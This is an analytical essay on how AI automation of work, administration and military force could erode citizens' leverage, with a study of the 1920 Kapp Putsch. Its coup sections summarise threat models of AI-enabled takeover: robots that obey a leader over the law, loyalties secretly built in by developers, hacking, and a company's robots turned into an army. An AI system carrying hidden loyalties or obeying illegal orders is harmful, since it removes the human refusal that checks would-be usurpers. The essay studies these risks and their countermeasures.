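# Whether AI Automates Work, Government or Force First, and What Citizens Can Still Refuse

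## Work, force and administration: what citizens can withhold

Every government depends on the cooperation of many people. Workers produce the goods, services and tax revenue it needs (the economic function). Officials register, tax, pay, license and judge people and carry out government decisions (the administrative function). Soldiers, police and security services use or threaten force, abroad or at home (the coercive function). All of these people can stop cooperating, and rulers have always had to take that into account. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that performs tasks that used to require human judgement, may let governments do some of this work without them. It might not automate all three functions at the same time. A country's factories could run without workers while its army still needed recruits, or the reverse.

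Ordinary cases show how non-cooperation hurts a ruler. When train drivers strike, freight stands in the yards, power stations run down their coal and the treasury loses tax on undelivered goods. When a soldier refuses to fire on a crowd, his commander must find another unit and guess whether it will obey. An official in a pensions office can quietly put off applying a new rule, and if enough colleagues do the same, the minister's policy never takes effect.

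Refusal means withholding cooperation in one of these functions, whether by strike, disobedience, desertion, resignation or deliberate delay. Leverage is the harm that citizens can credibly do to rulers' interests by refusing. Ten million workers who all want to stop work have little leverage if they cannot count on one another to do it and their rulers know this. Leverage also comes in degrees. A teachers' strike may win a pay rise without disrupting anything else the government wants to do. Citizens have a veto only where refusal in one function alone can stop a government's plan.

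### When a function counts as automated

Rulers have automated a function when they can keep it running adequately even if the people still working in it refuse to cooperate. The number of employees is a poor guide to this. A tax agency might employ 20,000 people but use software to issue assessments and collect payments. If all of them walk out and nine-tenths of the revenue still arrives, the treasury can wait for them to come back, so the function counts as automated even with its whole staff on the payroll. Another agency might have shrunk to 200 people and look far more automated, but if its systems halt within a day unless those people approve the payment runs, they can still cut off the state's income.

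What is adequate depends on what the ruler wants. Holding a capital city takes fewer obedient soldiers than invading a neighbour. It also depends on how long the machines must run without people. Machines that run unattended for a week will outlast strikers with three days of savings, but not strikers with three months of savings. Workers can lose leverage even before anyone switches the machines on, because a threat to walk out has little effect once both sides believe that the software could do the work.

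### Why elites gave up power

The most influential account of what people have gained through leverage comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson. *Our Argument* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006), a chapter of their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, divides society into a small elite and a large body of citizens whose interests conflict, typically over taxes and redistribution. An elite that governs alone does not want to share power, because a majority with votes would tax it. The elite holds de jure power, which institutions allocate. Citizens may still have de facto power, which rests on what a group can do to everyone else. The book lists the means as strikes, demonstrations, riots and, at the extreme, revolution. This list goes beyond refusal, since rioters do damage as well as withhold help.

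Citizens' de facto power is temporary. It usually takes a war, a slump or a harvest failure to bring enough people out at once, and even then they fail if the army puts them down. When enough people do come out, the elite can offer concessions and promise to continue them, but the citizens don't believe the promise because the elite will have no reason to keep it once they have gone home. The elite can also try repression, but this destroys lives and wealth, may bring sanctions, and, if it fails, leaves the elite facing the revolution it was trying to avoid. Where repression is too destructive or risky, the elite has to concede something that will outlast the crisis. The right to vote does this because it gives the people who want the concessions control over later decisions.

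J. R. Stephens, a leader of the Chartists, the British movement for workers' suffrage, said in 1839 that universal suffrage meant a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner for every working man. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) notes that he was right to ask for the vote rather than the coat, because he would have been given the coat only once. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought electoral reform to Parliament in 1831, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He conceded no more than he had to. The paper records that after the Reform Act of 1832, 813,000 people could vote and some 23 million could not.

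The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) sets out a one-round version of the model that is small enough to work through by hand. People can use their assets in the formal economy, where they earn a return A, or in a less productive informal one, where they earn B. An elite that rules alone would take everything ordinary people earned formally, so they work informally and keep what the elite cannot seize, (1 − θ)B, where θ is the share it takes. A revolution destroys part of the economy and leaves a fraction μ, which gives each person μA. People will therefore revolt if

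μA > (1 − θ)B.

If A is 100, B is 60 and θ is one third, ordinary people keep 40 under elite rule. If half the economy would survive a revolution, they would get 50 by revolting, so their threat to revolt is credible. Each member of the elite would also get 50 after a revolution, compared with 100 under democracy, so the elite extends the vote. If only 30 percent of the economy would survive, nobody revolts and the elite concedes nothing. The elite democratizes in this model only because promises are not binding without democracy. If both sides could commit to a bargain, the elite would stay in charge and keep taxes moderate in return for a payment.

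In Acemoglu and Robinson's original article, the threat of revolution varies over time, and lasting rights matter most to citizens who expect to lose their leverage. When revolution is rarely feasible, citizens expect their chance to vanish, so temporary handouts will not satisfy them and the elite must give them the vote. When it is often feasible, the elite can stay in power and redistribute each time the threat returns, because everybody knows that it will return. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France, where workers were less organized, extended the franchise.

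Scholars disagree about how well history supports the theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a review of around 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000, in which Haggard and Kaufman found the kind of conflict the theory requires in more than half. Treisman examined 270 episodes between 1800 and 2015 and found that popular mobilization preceded at least three-quarters of them, but he judged that only a third were deliberate concessions. In most of the others, he argues, authoritarian rulers blundered into democracy. The Academy objects that he defined a blunder very broadly, and that in 49 percent of his cases one authoritarian elite had replaced another before the transition, so the new elite's motives are unknown. It calls the support for the theory "not unequivocal". There is good evidence of popular pressure before democratization, but much less evidence that elites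 made the calculation the theory ascribes to them.

South Africa is the most telling case for the economic function. Its white rulers kept power by force for decades. But Acemoglu and Robinson write that as the economy developed, it depended more and more on the Black majority, and repression disrupted the businesses that the regime existed to protect. Sanctions and the end of the Cold War also mattered, so the case does not isolate the effect of labour. It does fit Acemoglu and Robinson's general claim that factory owners, who rely on cooperation in the workplace, have more to lose from unrest than landowners and are slower to use the army.

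The baseline model is weakest in its treatment of the army. It contains only social groups, and soldiers side with either the elite or the citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson admit this and name the military first among the areas they left out. Officials are not a separate party in the model either. This simplification does little harm for most purposes, but it becomes a serious gap once machines might replace soldiers and workers at different times. A single number, μ, represents both how well people can organize and whether anyone will shoot at them, and these could then change separately.

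### What automation would reverse

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, drew a gloomy conclusion from this theory in a 2021 essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?* He argues that industrialization helped democracy by making elites less resistant to it. Factory owners had less to fear from voters than landowners did, because factories are harder to confiscate and redistribute than land, and they profited from the schools that voters wanted. Resisting democracy also became riskier for elites, because workers crowded into cities where they could organize, states came to rely on mass armies, and a stoppage at one point in a long supply chain did damage all the way down it.

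Garfinkel expects full automation to undo these conditions. If machines do everything better and more cheaply, human labour loses nearly all its value, and strikes and resistance to conscription give citizens almost no leverage. If machines can also suppress protest more effectively than people do, the elite no longer has to fear revolt. The elite would also have more to lose from democracy. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments, so demands for radical redistribution would be likely to grow, and educating the public would no longer make anyone rich. He sees the present as a period between industrialization and automation in which democracy happens to thrive.

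He does not put much weight on the theory. He warns that explanations of this kind are very hard to confirm, and that Acemoglu and Robinson's leaves many historical cases unexplained and neglects culture. His own bet against democracy rests largely on a cruder observation, that states have existed for about five thousand years but democracy has been common among them for about two hundred. He says adding the economic theories makes the analysis murkier but not more reassuring.

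The inference has some support from Acemoglu and Robinson, who developed the theory and relied on the same mechanism. In 2006 they called the future of democracy bright, partly because technology had been raising the value of workers' skills and narrowing the gap between elites and citizens. A technology that made those skills worthless would remove that reason for hope, but not their other reasons, globalization and the end of the Cold War.

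Rich democracies may be sturdier than this implies. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, counts 69 breakdowns of democracy between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income per head above $10,000. He argues that elections allow such countries to correct course, because politicians who ignore people harmed by a new technology risk losing office. He also accepts that weapons and surveillance affect how hard it is to exclude citizens from power, and he mentions the possibility of a fully "robotized" police force. But every country in his record needed its workers and relied on human police, so the record provides little evidence about a rich country that did neither.

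### Rights also need people

Votes and access to courts are formal rights rather than leverage in the sense used so far, because a citizen can have them in full and still have no way to punish a ruler who ignores them. Votes and court rulings also need people to carry them out. Clerks have to count the ballots, a defeated minister's staff have to take orders from his successor, and a guard has to unlock the door when a judge frees a prisoner.

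Former slaves in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but the planters kept their land and local power. The planters responded with intimidation, violence and restrictions on workers' movement, and eventually with disenfranchisement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences presents this as a case of de facto power cancelling a change in de jure power.

This bears on the claim that the vote is a lasting concession. Acemoglu and Robinson think democracies tend to persist because citizens build parties and unions that they will fight to keep, and because a majority in power may have more control over the military than it had before. Both supports depend largely on people's ability to refuse. A union is less able to defend the constitution if it cannot stop production, and a majority's control over the army may offer less protection if a handful of people can direct it without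 the soldiers' consent. Habit and law can help rights last after citizens lose some of the leverage that won them, perhaps for a long time. But citizens have never lost all of it, so we don't know whether their rights would survive that.

### Two orders

In Garfinkel's scenario, everything is already automated, workers have lost their value, and machines do the policing. Automation could reach that point in different orders. In a production-first order, machines take over the economy while armies, police and civil services still depend on people. A general strike would then achieve little, but a ruler who wanted to abolish elections would still need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. In a coercion-first order, rulers automate force, usually together with administration, while the economy still depends on workers. Protesters could no longer hope that troops would change sides, but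 a strike would still cost the government money.

One view is that if work, administration and force are all eventually automated, the order doesn't matter, because citizens end up with nothing left to withhold either way. The argument that it does matter depends on what happens in between. A group whose cooperation rulers still need has a temporary advantage of the kind Acemoglu and Robinson describe, and may be able to turn it into a lasting one before it disappears. Rulers can use the interval too. A government that already has obedient machines for soldiers might dismantle the unions, courts and elections that would otherwise protect people when their work is no longer needed.

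## Two scenarios that put the functions in opposite order

Three works published between January and April 2025 describe how AI could free rulers from their need for people. Two start with companies replacing their staff, and the third starts with an army replacing its soldiers. Where the replacement starts affects what citizens could still do about it.

### Production first

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways people keep an economy or a state working in their interest. People can steer these on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also influence them without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, clerks and recruits. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may well matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it. They argue that people could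 lose both kinds without a sudden leap in AI or anybody planning it.

The paper doesn't specify which function AI automates first. It covers the economy, culture and the state in turn, and predicts that problems in each will spread to the others. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) does give an order, starting with companies, moving to government revenue, and only then considering what a state will do with people it no longer needs. Together, the two works describe a sequence that begins with work and ends with force.

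Drago and Laine's scenario starts with recruitment. A chief executive can buy, for $10,000 a year, a system that does a junior employee's work 20 percent faster and 10 percent better. Without firing anyone, she hires fewer graduates that year and fewer still the next. Then a recession or a bad quarter gives her a reason to announce layoffs, and the most junior grades disappear. Better systems replace middle managers and later senior ones, until some firms have only their top executives left, and perhaps not even them. Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement. Competition drives it, because a firm that keeps its people will lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers can copy software for the price of computing power and pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. People also stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which gives employers even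 more reason to buy machines.

Staff can still strike at this point, and a strike will hurt wherever the firm still needs them. But pyramid replacement makes strikes hard to organize, because the first people to lose out are graduates who were never hired and have no work to withhold, while the senior staff who could halt the firm are the last to feel threatened. Drago and Laine expect office work to be automated first because robotics lags behind software, although they count driving and factory work among the physical jobs at risk. Bank employees could therefore lose their leverage years before electricians do.

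Income then moves away from workers. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. If machines do the work, their owners receive the income, and governments will look there for revenue. Drago and Laine suggest looking for this shift in the tax accounts. In 2022, corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of the revenue of the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia's government gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. As OECD countries move closer to the Saudi pattern, with AI companies in place of oil wells, their governments depend less on wages.

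Tax and consumer boycotts also lose most of their force here, because citizens have hardly any taxable income and hardly anything to spend. The companies that own the systems gain something to withhold, since a government that depends on their taxes has to worry about keeping them happy. Drago and Laine expect the leading AI developers, if they succeed, to wield economic power that only states have had until now.

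How far wages would fall is guesswork. Drago and Laine quote Matthew Barnett, a researcher on the economics of AI, whose personal guess is that the chance of wages crashing below subsistence level is roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. The chain doesn't depend on so drastic a fall. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder case in which the economy grows fast and people live well on investments or welfare payments, while machines make more and more of the economic decisions. There, too, the government has stopped depending on wages.

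A government that taxes wages benefits from schools, roads and honest courts because they make its citizens more productive. Drago and Laine argue that it loses this reason to look after people once they no longer bring in the revenue, and they compare it with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution, the obvious remedy, creates a problem of its own. If the government taxes the AI companies and pays everybody an income, people are safe from poverty, but they can no longer withhold much from the state, while the state can withhold their living from them. Anyone who protests has to consider that next month's payment might not arrive.

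The Intelligence Curse argues that citizens have bargaining power because leaders cannot have an economy or a military without them. At this point in the chain, leaders can have an economy without them but not a military. Clerks can still refuse to stop a critic's payments, and police can refuse to clear a square. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population that its soldiers and police come from, because those forces could overthrow it or let someone else do so. Ordinary citizens therefore keep some protection, but it depends on what a much smaller group is willing to do for them.

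Kulveit and colleagues offer several reasons why the government would go on to replace its officials and police. Rival states may do so and gain an advantage. Software can handle more cases than civil servants and may cost less in the long run. Automation also gives rulers more control, because machines that work as intended don't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. With good enough surveillance, a government could break up protests before they grew large enough to matter. Citizens could then refuse only through the few people still needed to run the systems.

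This last step is the weakest in the chain. A government that no longer relies on taxing its citizens' wages doesn't have to replace its police. It could pay them well instead, and Kulveit and colleagues note that rentier states use their wealth to keep the military loyal. Ministries also don't face the competition that companies do, since no rival tax office will drive a slow one out of business. Government clerks do much the same work as a bank's junior staff, so the technology to replace them may come early, but governments may be slow to use it. Rivalry between states is the motive most likely to overcome this inertia, and because it doesn't depend on how many workers the country's firms have replaced, it could lead a government to automate its army first.

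### Coercion first

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explores that possibility. The paper considers systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking and public administration, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI in April 2025 was far from this, but the three authors thought it likely enough within five or ten years to be worth preparing for. Coup plotters normally have to win over soldiers, and anyone they approach may refuse or report them. With such systems, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could stage a coup without human soldiers.

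The chain begins with fear of a foreign rival. Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious about machines that fight without supervision. But if millions of AI researchers are improving weapons at once, an army that waits may fall behind, and the risk of a coup will look theoretical by comparison. An international crisis would leave even less time for safeguards. The war in Ukraine provides some evidence of how strong this pressure is in practice.

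At this stage people can still refuse almost everywhere. Engineers can decline to build the systems, a legislature can decline to fund them, officers can object, and workers in every other industry can strike. But few will want to, because refusing would hold back their own country's defences over a danger nobody can see yet.

The outcome then depends on whom the machines obey. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a government buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state, also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law, but give no clear guidance on which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey him. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. At present, military AI carries out instructions, and human operators are responsible for whether those instructions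 are legal. Without the operators, nobody below the leader could refuse an order unless the machines were designed to be able to. Other people could also gain control of the robots by hacking them or through loyalties that a developer had secretly built in.

The leader doesn't need to replace the whole army to seize power. Forethought writes that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" where these could keep other forces from intervening. If so, the danger arises long before machines have replaced every soldier, because a machine force that couldn't defend the country might still be able to seize its capital.

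The coercion-first order depends heavily on this claim, and history supports it less firmly than it seems to. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but a few battalions win only if the rest of the army stays in its barracks. Forethought notes that plotters often achieve this by making their success seem inevitable. Troops may stand aside because they don't want to shoot at comrades or end up on the losing side. Against machines, they might be readier to fight because they wouldn't be shooting at comrades, or they might give up sooner, knowing that the machines would fire without hesitation. Past coups can't settle this, because human soldiers carried them out. They are also a poor guide to mature democracies, where, as Forethought acknowledges, the military rarely even attempts a coup. As long as part of the army is human, its soldiers can still refuse to stay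 in their barracks.

Suppose the coup succeeds anyway. The new ruler holds the capital, but people still run the ports and power stations, and they can strike. Forethought answers that AI workers might replace the strikers, and that the ruler could later replace even the people who had helped him. The strike fails if machines can take over essential work within days, but if that takes years, the ruler has to bargain with the strikers or try to frighten them back to work. Robots can guard a power station and arrest its engineers, but he still needs somebody who knows how to run it. A ruler who has automated force but still depends on human workers is therefore less secure than the one in Forethought's scenario, who can automate the economy soon afterwards.

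Forethought also describes how a leader might take power through the civil service, without an armed takeover. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers selectively, for instance to prosecute opponents for offences that everyone else gets away with. Officials can delay, leak or refuse such orders, but software loyal to the leader would carry them out. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies such as electoral commissions, which exist to check the people in power. Replacing their staff with AI would remove people who could refuse, even while the economy still ran on human work.

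### Order, speed and intent

Neither scenario keeps strictly to its order. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, rivalry between states could hurry governments into automating their armies at any point. In one of Forethought's illustrations, production comes first, and force follows because one man owns the factories. A company automates its own AI research, replaces all its employees, and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots manufacture an army of tiny drones and takes over the country. Forethought also warns that taxes on AI companies could make governments less accountable to citizens, which is the central claim of *The Intelligence Curse*.

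The authors differ more sharply over speed. Kulveit and colleagues think a long run of small improvements in AI is enough, however many years firms and ministries take to adopt them. Drago and Laine think AI that can do most jobs may be only a few years away, but they expect layoffs to come in waves, each triggered by a better system or an economic downturn. A coup could be over in a day, although the military purchases that make it possible might take years. Citizens would have very little time to respond to a coup, though they would know it had happened. They have more time to respond to a gradual loss but may not notice that they need to.

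Nobody in the production-first chain has to want power over anyone. The chief executive wants lower costs, the treasury wants revenue, and the minister wants a benefits office that answers letters. A coup needs somebody willing to seize power, though that person may not be willing at the outset. Forethought suggests that many leaders would be opportunists who might press for obedient machines for everyday reasons and consider a coup only once they found they could carry one out.

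The difference in intent also affects how easily people can refuse together. An order to arrest the legislature reaches many soldiers and officials on the same morning, and each can guess that the others are appalled too. A hiring freeze gives nobody an order to disobey, and workers who lose their leverage one job grade and one industry at a time may never all see a reason to stop work at the same time. In that respect, citizens may find a coup easier to resist, if enough of them still do work that the new ruler needs.

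### Which threat is larger?

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) compared the two dangers. He reviewed research in political science, economics and security studies on why democracies arose and why they lasted, and asked how AI would affect each cause. He attributes their rise to growth that reduced inequality, rulers' need for citizens who would fight in wars and pay for them, and the increasing value of educated workers. He attributes their survival to better economic performance, success in war and better decisions. He thinks AI could weaken all of these, although he expects economic growth itself to continue. His abstract concludes that automated labour and a possible rise in inequality threaten democracies most, while automated armies and cheaper repression contribute.

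The ranking in the abstract is an informed opinion that readers can't check from the review. A review can support a ranking like this if it measures both threats on the same scale, for instance by comparing studies that estimate how much each factor changes the risk that a democracy breaks down. Von Knebel sorts theories into groups and discusses the evidence for each, but he doesn't describe how he searched for studies, report how many he found, or put probabilities on the outcomes. The main text sets out an economic path to dictatorship and a military one, and the conclusion presents both as the most plausible and worrying, without placing either above the other. He also acknowledges that modern democracy is so young that samples are small and many other factors could explain the results.

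Von Knebel's treatment of revolt may also have biased his conclusion. He concentrates on transitions that people in power started or assisted, and leaves revolutions aside. Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson, he thinks fear of overthrow probably wasn't the main force behind democracy. He bases this partly on the fact that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of people's power to refuse, because strikers don't need guns and soldiers who mutiny already have them. If rulers had more reason to fear their people than he allows, then machines that remove this fear deserve more weight than he gives them.

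Even a well-founded ranking by harm would not settle which function is automated first, because the automation of labour could do more harm to democracy in the long run and still come second. Von Knebel's economic path depends partly on workers' loss of leverage, but also largely on inequality and the elite's fear of redistribution, as in Garfinkel's essay. That fear could grow in a country where strikes still work.

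### Objections to both chains

If the economy changes slowly, voters have years to respond. Norway is the encouraging example. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable, mostly honest civil service. Its national fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. This agrees with Boix's argument that elections let rich democracies correct course. Many of the countries that stand to earn the most from AI are already democracies.

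Voters may get their warning late, however. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over a growing share of tasks until none remain for people. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the tasks that machines can't yet do, and collapse only shortly before the end. Voters whose pay is rising have little reason to demand protection. By the time they do, the companies that profited will have had years to spend their gains on lobbying. Drago and Laine add that a country which taxes AI heavily enough to give everyone an income could fall behind one that doesn't. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, for its finding that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and almost never from deliberate policy. That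 is a reason to doubt that voters would achieve equality, but they might still keep their democracy.

Norway doesn't quite answer these worries. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides only about 30 percent of its government's revenue, so the government has always needed people who work and pay tax. Norway managed a windfall well, but it has never had to protect citizens whose work was worth nothing to the state. Von Knebel cites research suggesting that economic development helps keep democracies from starting to slide towards autocracy but doesn't protect them once the slide has begun, after which only about one in five avoids breakdown. This suggests that voters would do best to act early. The production-first order does give them one advantage, because soldiers and officials still carry out the government's orders. If voters elect a new government that wants to tax the AI companies,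 it will have a civil service to collect the money, and the company directors will have no army to stop it.

The coup scenario is open to a different objection, that armed forces already have strong norms against seizing power and would write legal limits into their machines. Forethought partly agrees, and expects pressure to make military AI follow the law and close scrutiny before anyone deploys it. It also proposes rules that would train the machines to refuse illegal orders and divide control so that no one person commands enough of them for a coup. If several officers shared control of large groups of weapons, each could still refuse.

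Forethought doubts that such limits will hold on their own. A head of state has lawful authority over the armed forces and can use it to demand obedience. The law may also be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when rival authorities each claim to be acting legally. Generals may be reluctant to let robots refuse unlawful orders, since the robots might wrongly refuse lawful ones in battle. Governments also cut corners in emergencies. Still, Forethought doesn't think a coup is inevitable, and believes countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them started at once. A leader may not be able to remove every safeguard alone, and an opportunist may never attempt a coup if no easy opportunity appears.

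Drago and Laine are undecided about whether machine armies would make coups easier. Such armies would help a plotter because fewer people have to go along with an order. But programmers can write permissions into the software, and these may bind commanders more tightly than custom does. Much depends on who can change the software. Today, millions of soldiers uphold the norm against coups because they would refuse to join one. A limit in code could work just as well, but it might depend on only a few dozen people, whom a leader could replace.

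Both chains also assume that some time passes between the automation of one function and the next, but Forethought raises the possibility that there may be very little. Once AI systems can do the research that improves AI software and chips, progress may speed up so much that AI becomes able to replace most workers, develop weapons and plan strategy at around the same time. The machines may also be interchangeable. A robot that can load a lorry might be able to carry a weapon, and a factory that makes delivery drones might switch to armed ones. Forethought therefore recommends that governments regulate such factories according to what they could produce, whatever their owners intend. A country that had automated its warehouses might already have most of the machines it needed for an army. Similarly, a program that checks insurance claims could probably check benefit claims too.

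But automating a function takes enough working machines in the right places, as well as the technology. Software spreads quickly, whereas manufacturers have to build robots one by one. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1, but only after manufacturers have scaled up production. Companies have to deal with regulators and unions, armies have to test their weapons, and civil services may need new laws before software can make decisions. Even if all the abilities appeared in the same year, institutions could therefore automate the functions at different times. The order would then depend less on which jobs were easiest to automate than on who was in the greatest hurry. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose control of different parts of society at different rates, but also expect each loss to hasten the others. A company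 that no longer needs workers, for example, can spend its profits persuading the government to deregulate AI.

How useful an interval is depends on its length and on what people want to do with it. Workers can organize a strike against a coup in days. A legislature might need a year or more to divide control over military machines among several officers, and building a party or a union that can defend the constitution takes far longer. If force were automated six months before the economy, workers might still defeat a usurper, but they would have little time to turn their leverage into anything lasting. In Forethought's fastest scenarios, a few people have sole access to the best AI and conceal what it can do. Citizens might then learn they had leverage only after losing it, and the order in which the functions were automated would make no difference to them.

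## The Kapp Putsch of 1920: officials and workers against an army

In Forethought's coup scenario, a leader takes the capital with machines that obey him but may still need people to run everything else. Something similar happened in Germany in March 1920, with human soldiers instead of machines. The plotters had troops who followed orders, and the elected government had almost none in Berlin that would fight for it, but the coup collapsed within five days.

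The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to shrink its armed forces. Early in 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered Free Corps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers, to disband. They included a naval brigade under Captain Hermann Ehrhardt. On 10 March General Walther von Lüttwitz, the commander of troops in and around Berlin, demanded that the government withdraw the order and hold early elections. When Noske told him to resign, Lüttwitz sent the brigade to take the city. His candidate for chancellor was Wolfgang Kapp, who ran the agricultural credit banks of East Prussia.

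### Five days in March

The Chancellery telephoned Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant, at three in the morning on Saturday 13 March. Brecht (1966) writes in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)* that Noske had asked his generals to fight and all but one had advised against it. General Hans von Seeckt explained, "The German army does not shoot at the German army". Noske was willing to ambush the brigade in a park with one company and some machine guns, but the cabinet chose to leave for Dresden to avoid capture. On the way out, the government's press chief, who had handwritten the names of the Social Democratic ministers on a call for a general strike, gave it to Brecht, who passed it to the newspapers.

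The brigade marched in soon afterwards. The historian Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, puts its strength at 5,000 soldiers, and other accounts go as high as 6,000. The soldiers occupied road junctions, newspaper offices and ministries, and Kapp proclaimed himself chancellor. A man with two soldiers carrying hand grenades asked Brecht whether he would work for Kapp. Brecht said that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, put on his overcoat and left with the Chancellery's metal stamps in his pockets. He took them because he remembered how bare the revolutionaries' first decrees had looked in 1918 without an official stamp.

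That afternoon the main federations of manual and white-collar unions backed the strike. It took hold in Berlin on Sunday 14 March, and the Communist Party, which had at first refused to join, changed its mind. Meanwhile, the ministers had found Dresden unsafe. The regional commander there refused to work with Kapp but would not back President Friedrich Ebert unconditionally, so the ministers took a night train towards Stuttgart, where the garrison proved loyal.

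On Monday 15 March the strike spread to the whole country. Schneider says 12 million people took part, a figure some accounts treat as an upper limit. Trains and trams stopped, nobody delivered letters or connected telephone calls, and no newspapers appeared. Berlin also lost its electricity, gas and water, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images. When Brecht had rung his brother on Saturday morning to ask what he would do in Brecht's place, his brother said he didn't know, but he expected the services to fail and said he was going to fill his bathtub.

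Kapp offered union representatives a place in his government. When Carl Legien, the head of the largest union federation, turned him down, Kapp publicly threatened strike leaders and pickets with the firing squad. Free Corps soldiers shot at strikers and marchers in several towns, but the strikers held out, and on 16 March the civil servants' federation added its support. Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up on 17 March. The brigade left the next day, and when onlookers at the Brandenburg Gate booed, its soldiers fired machine guns into the crowd and killed 12 people.

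### What the strike did and what the officials did

The officials refused before the workers did. Brecht walked out on Saturday morning, past commuters who had not yet heard about the coup. The strike took hold in Berlin on Sunday and reached the rest of Germany on Monday. The officials' refusal left Kapp with buildings he could not use. The historian David Clay Large writes in an encyclopedia entry, *Kapp Putsch*, that the plotters took three days to find someone to type the manifesto announcing that they had seized power, and that the missing stamps held up other paperwork.

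The Reichsbank, the central bank, refused to pay the soldiers' wages. Kapp then told Ehrhardt to take the money from the state treasury, and Ehrhardt replied that he was an officer, not a bank robber. The bank's refusal therefore worked partly because Ehrhardt would not take the money by force. A less scrupulous commander would have had the cash that afternoon, but he would have needed more every week, and people to collect the taxes that funded it.

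The strike stopped soldiers from moving by train, forced military units in Berlin to communicate by courier, and prevented Kapp from claiming that life was going on as normal. It also hurt the strikers, who had no water either, and they could not have kept it up indefinitely. Officials can hold out for longer with less harm to the public, but there are fewer of them, and a new government can replace or arrest them one at a time.

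In practice the two overlapped. Government offices closed along with the factories, so a clerk who stayed at home on Tuesday was both a striker and an official refusing to serve. Not all officials refused, however. A considerable number in the eastern provinces sided with Kapp, and Prussia later removed 88 county administrators and six more senior officials for being willing to follow him. Even in Berlin the officials' motives are in doubt. Brecht writes that most of the top officials were loyal, whereas Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*, a chronology that draws here on the historian Eberhard Kolb, describes the ministerial bureaucracy as waiting to see what happened. Officials waiting to see who would win would have noticed whether the trams were running, so the strike probably kept many of them from going over to Kapp on the Monday or Tuesday.

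Accounts differ on how much credit each group deserves, partly because of who wrote them. Schneider, writing for a foundation close to the Social Democrats, says the unions saved democracy. Brecht, a former official, gives equal weight to the workers, the officials and the shallowness of the putsch itself. Large calls the claim that Berlin's workers saved the republic single-handedly a "mythology" and regards the other opposition as just as crucial. Together, the two groups were enough to defeat a government that held the capital by force, but the case can't show whether either could have done so alone, since neither refused without the other.

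### The army that stood aside

Another explanation, which puts less weight on civilian refusal, is that Kapp failed because he never had more than a fraction of the army or the political right behind him. Large notes that the central military command neither opposed the putsch nor assisted it. *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin 1920*, from German History in Documents and Images, records that some officers refused to obey Kapp and Lüttwitz. Several prominent conservatives declined posts in the new government. When Lüttwitz tried to carry on for another day without Kapp, his commanders deserted him.

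The putsch bears on Forethought's claim that a few battalions can be enough if other forces stay out of the way. In Berlin the other forces did stay out of the way and the brigade met no resistance, but the plotters still could not govern. The army's neutrality may also have depended on the civilians. Large says Seeckt was waiting to see how the rebels fared, and within two days he could see that they had no trains, no money and no typist. If the ministries had opened as usual on Monday, some of the waiting officers might well have joined the rebels. Historians disagree about whether a better organized coup could have succeeded.

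The elected government's survival also mattered. From Stuttgart the cabinet could refuse to negotiate with Kapp, find out which garrisons were loyal and remain the authority to which officials owed obedience. An official who turned Kapp away could say that he already had a chancellor. Brecht contrasts this with 1932 and 1933, when the constitutional president himself appointed Franz von Papen and then Hitler as chancellor. Officials who felt bound by their oath had a clear reason to refuse Kapp in 1920, but in 1933 the same oath required them to keep working.

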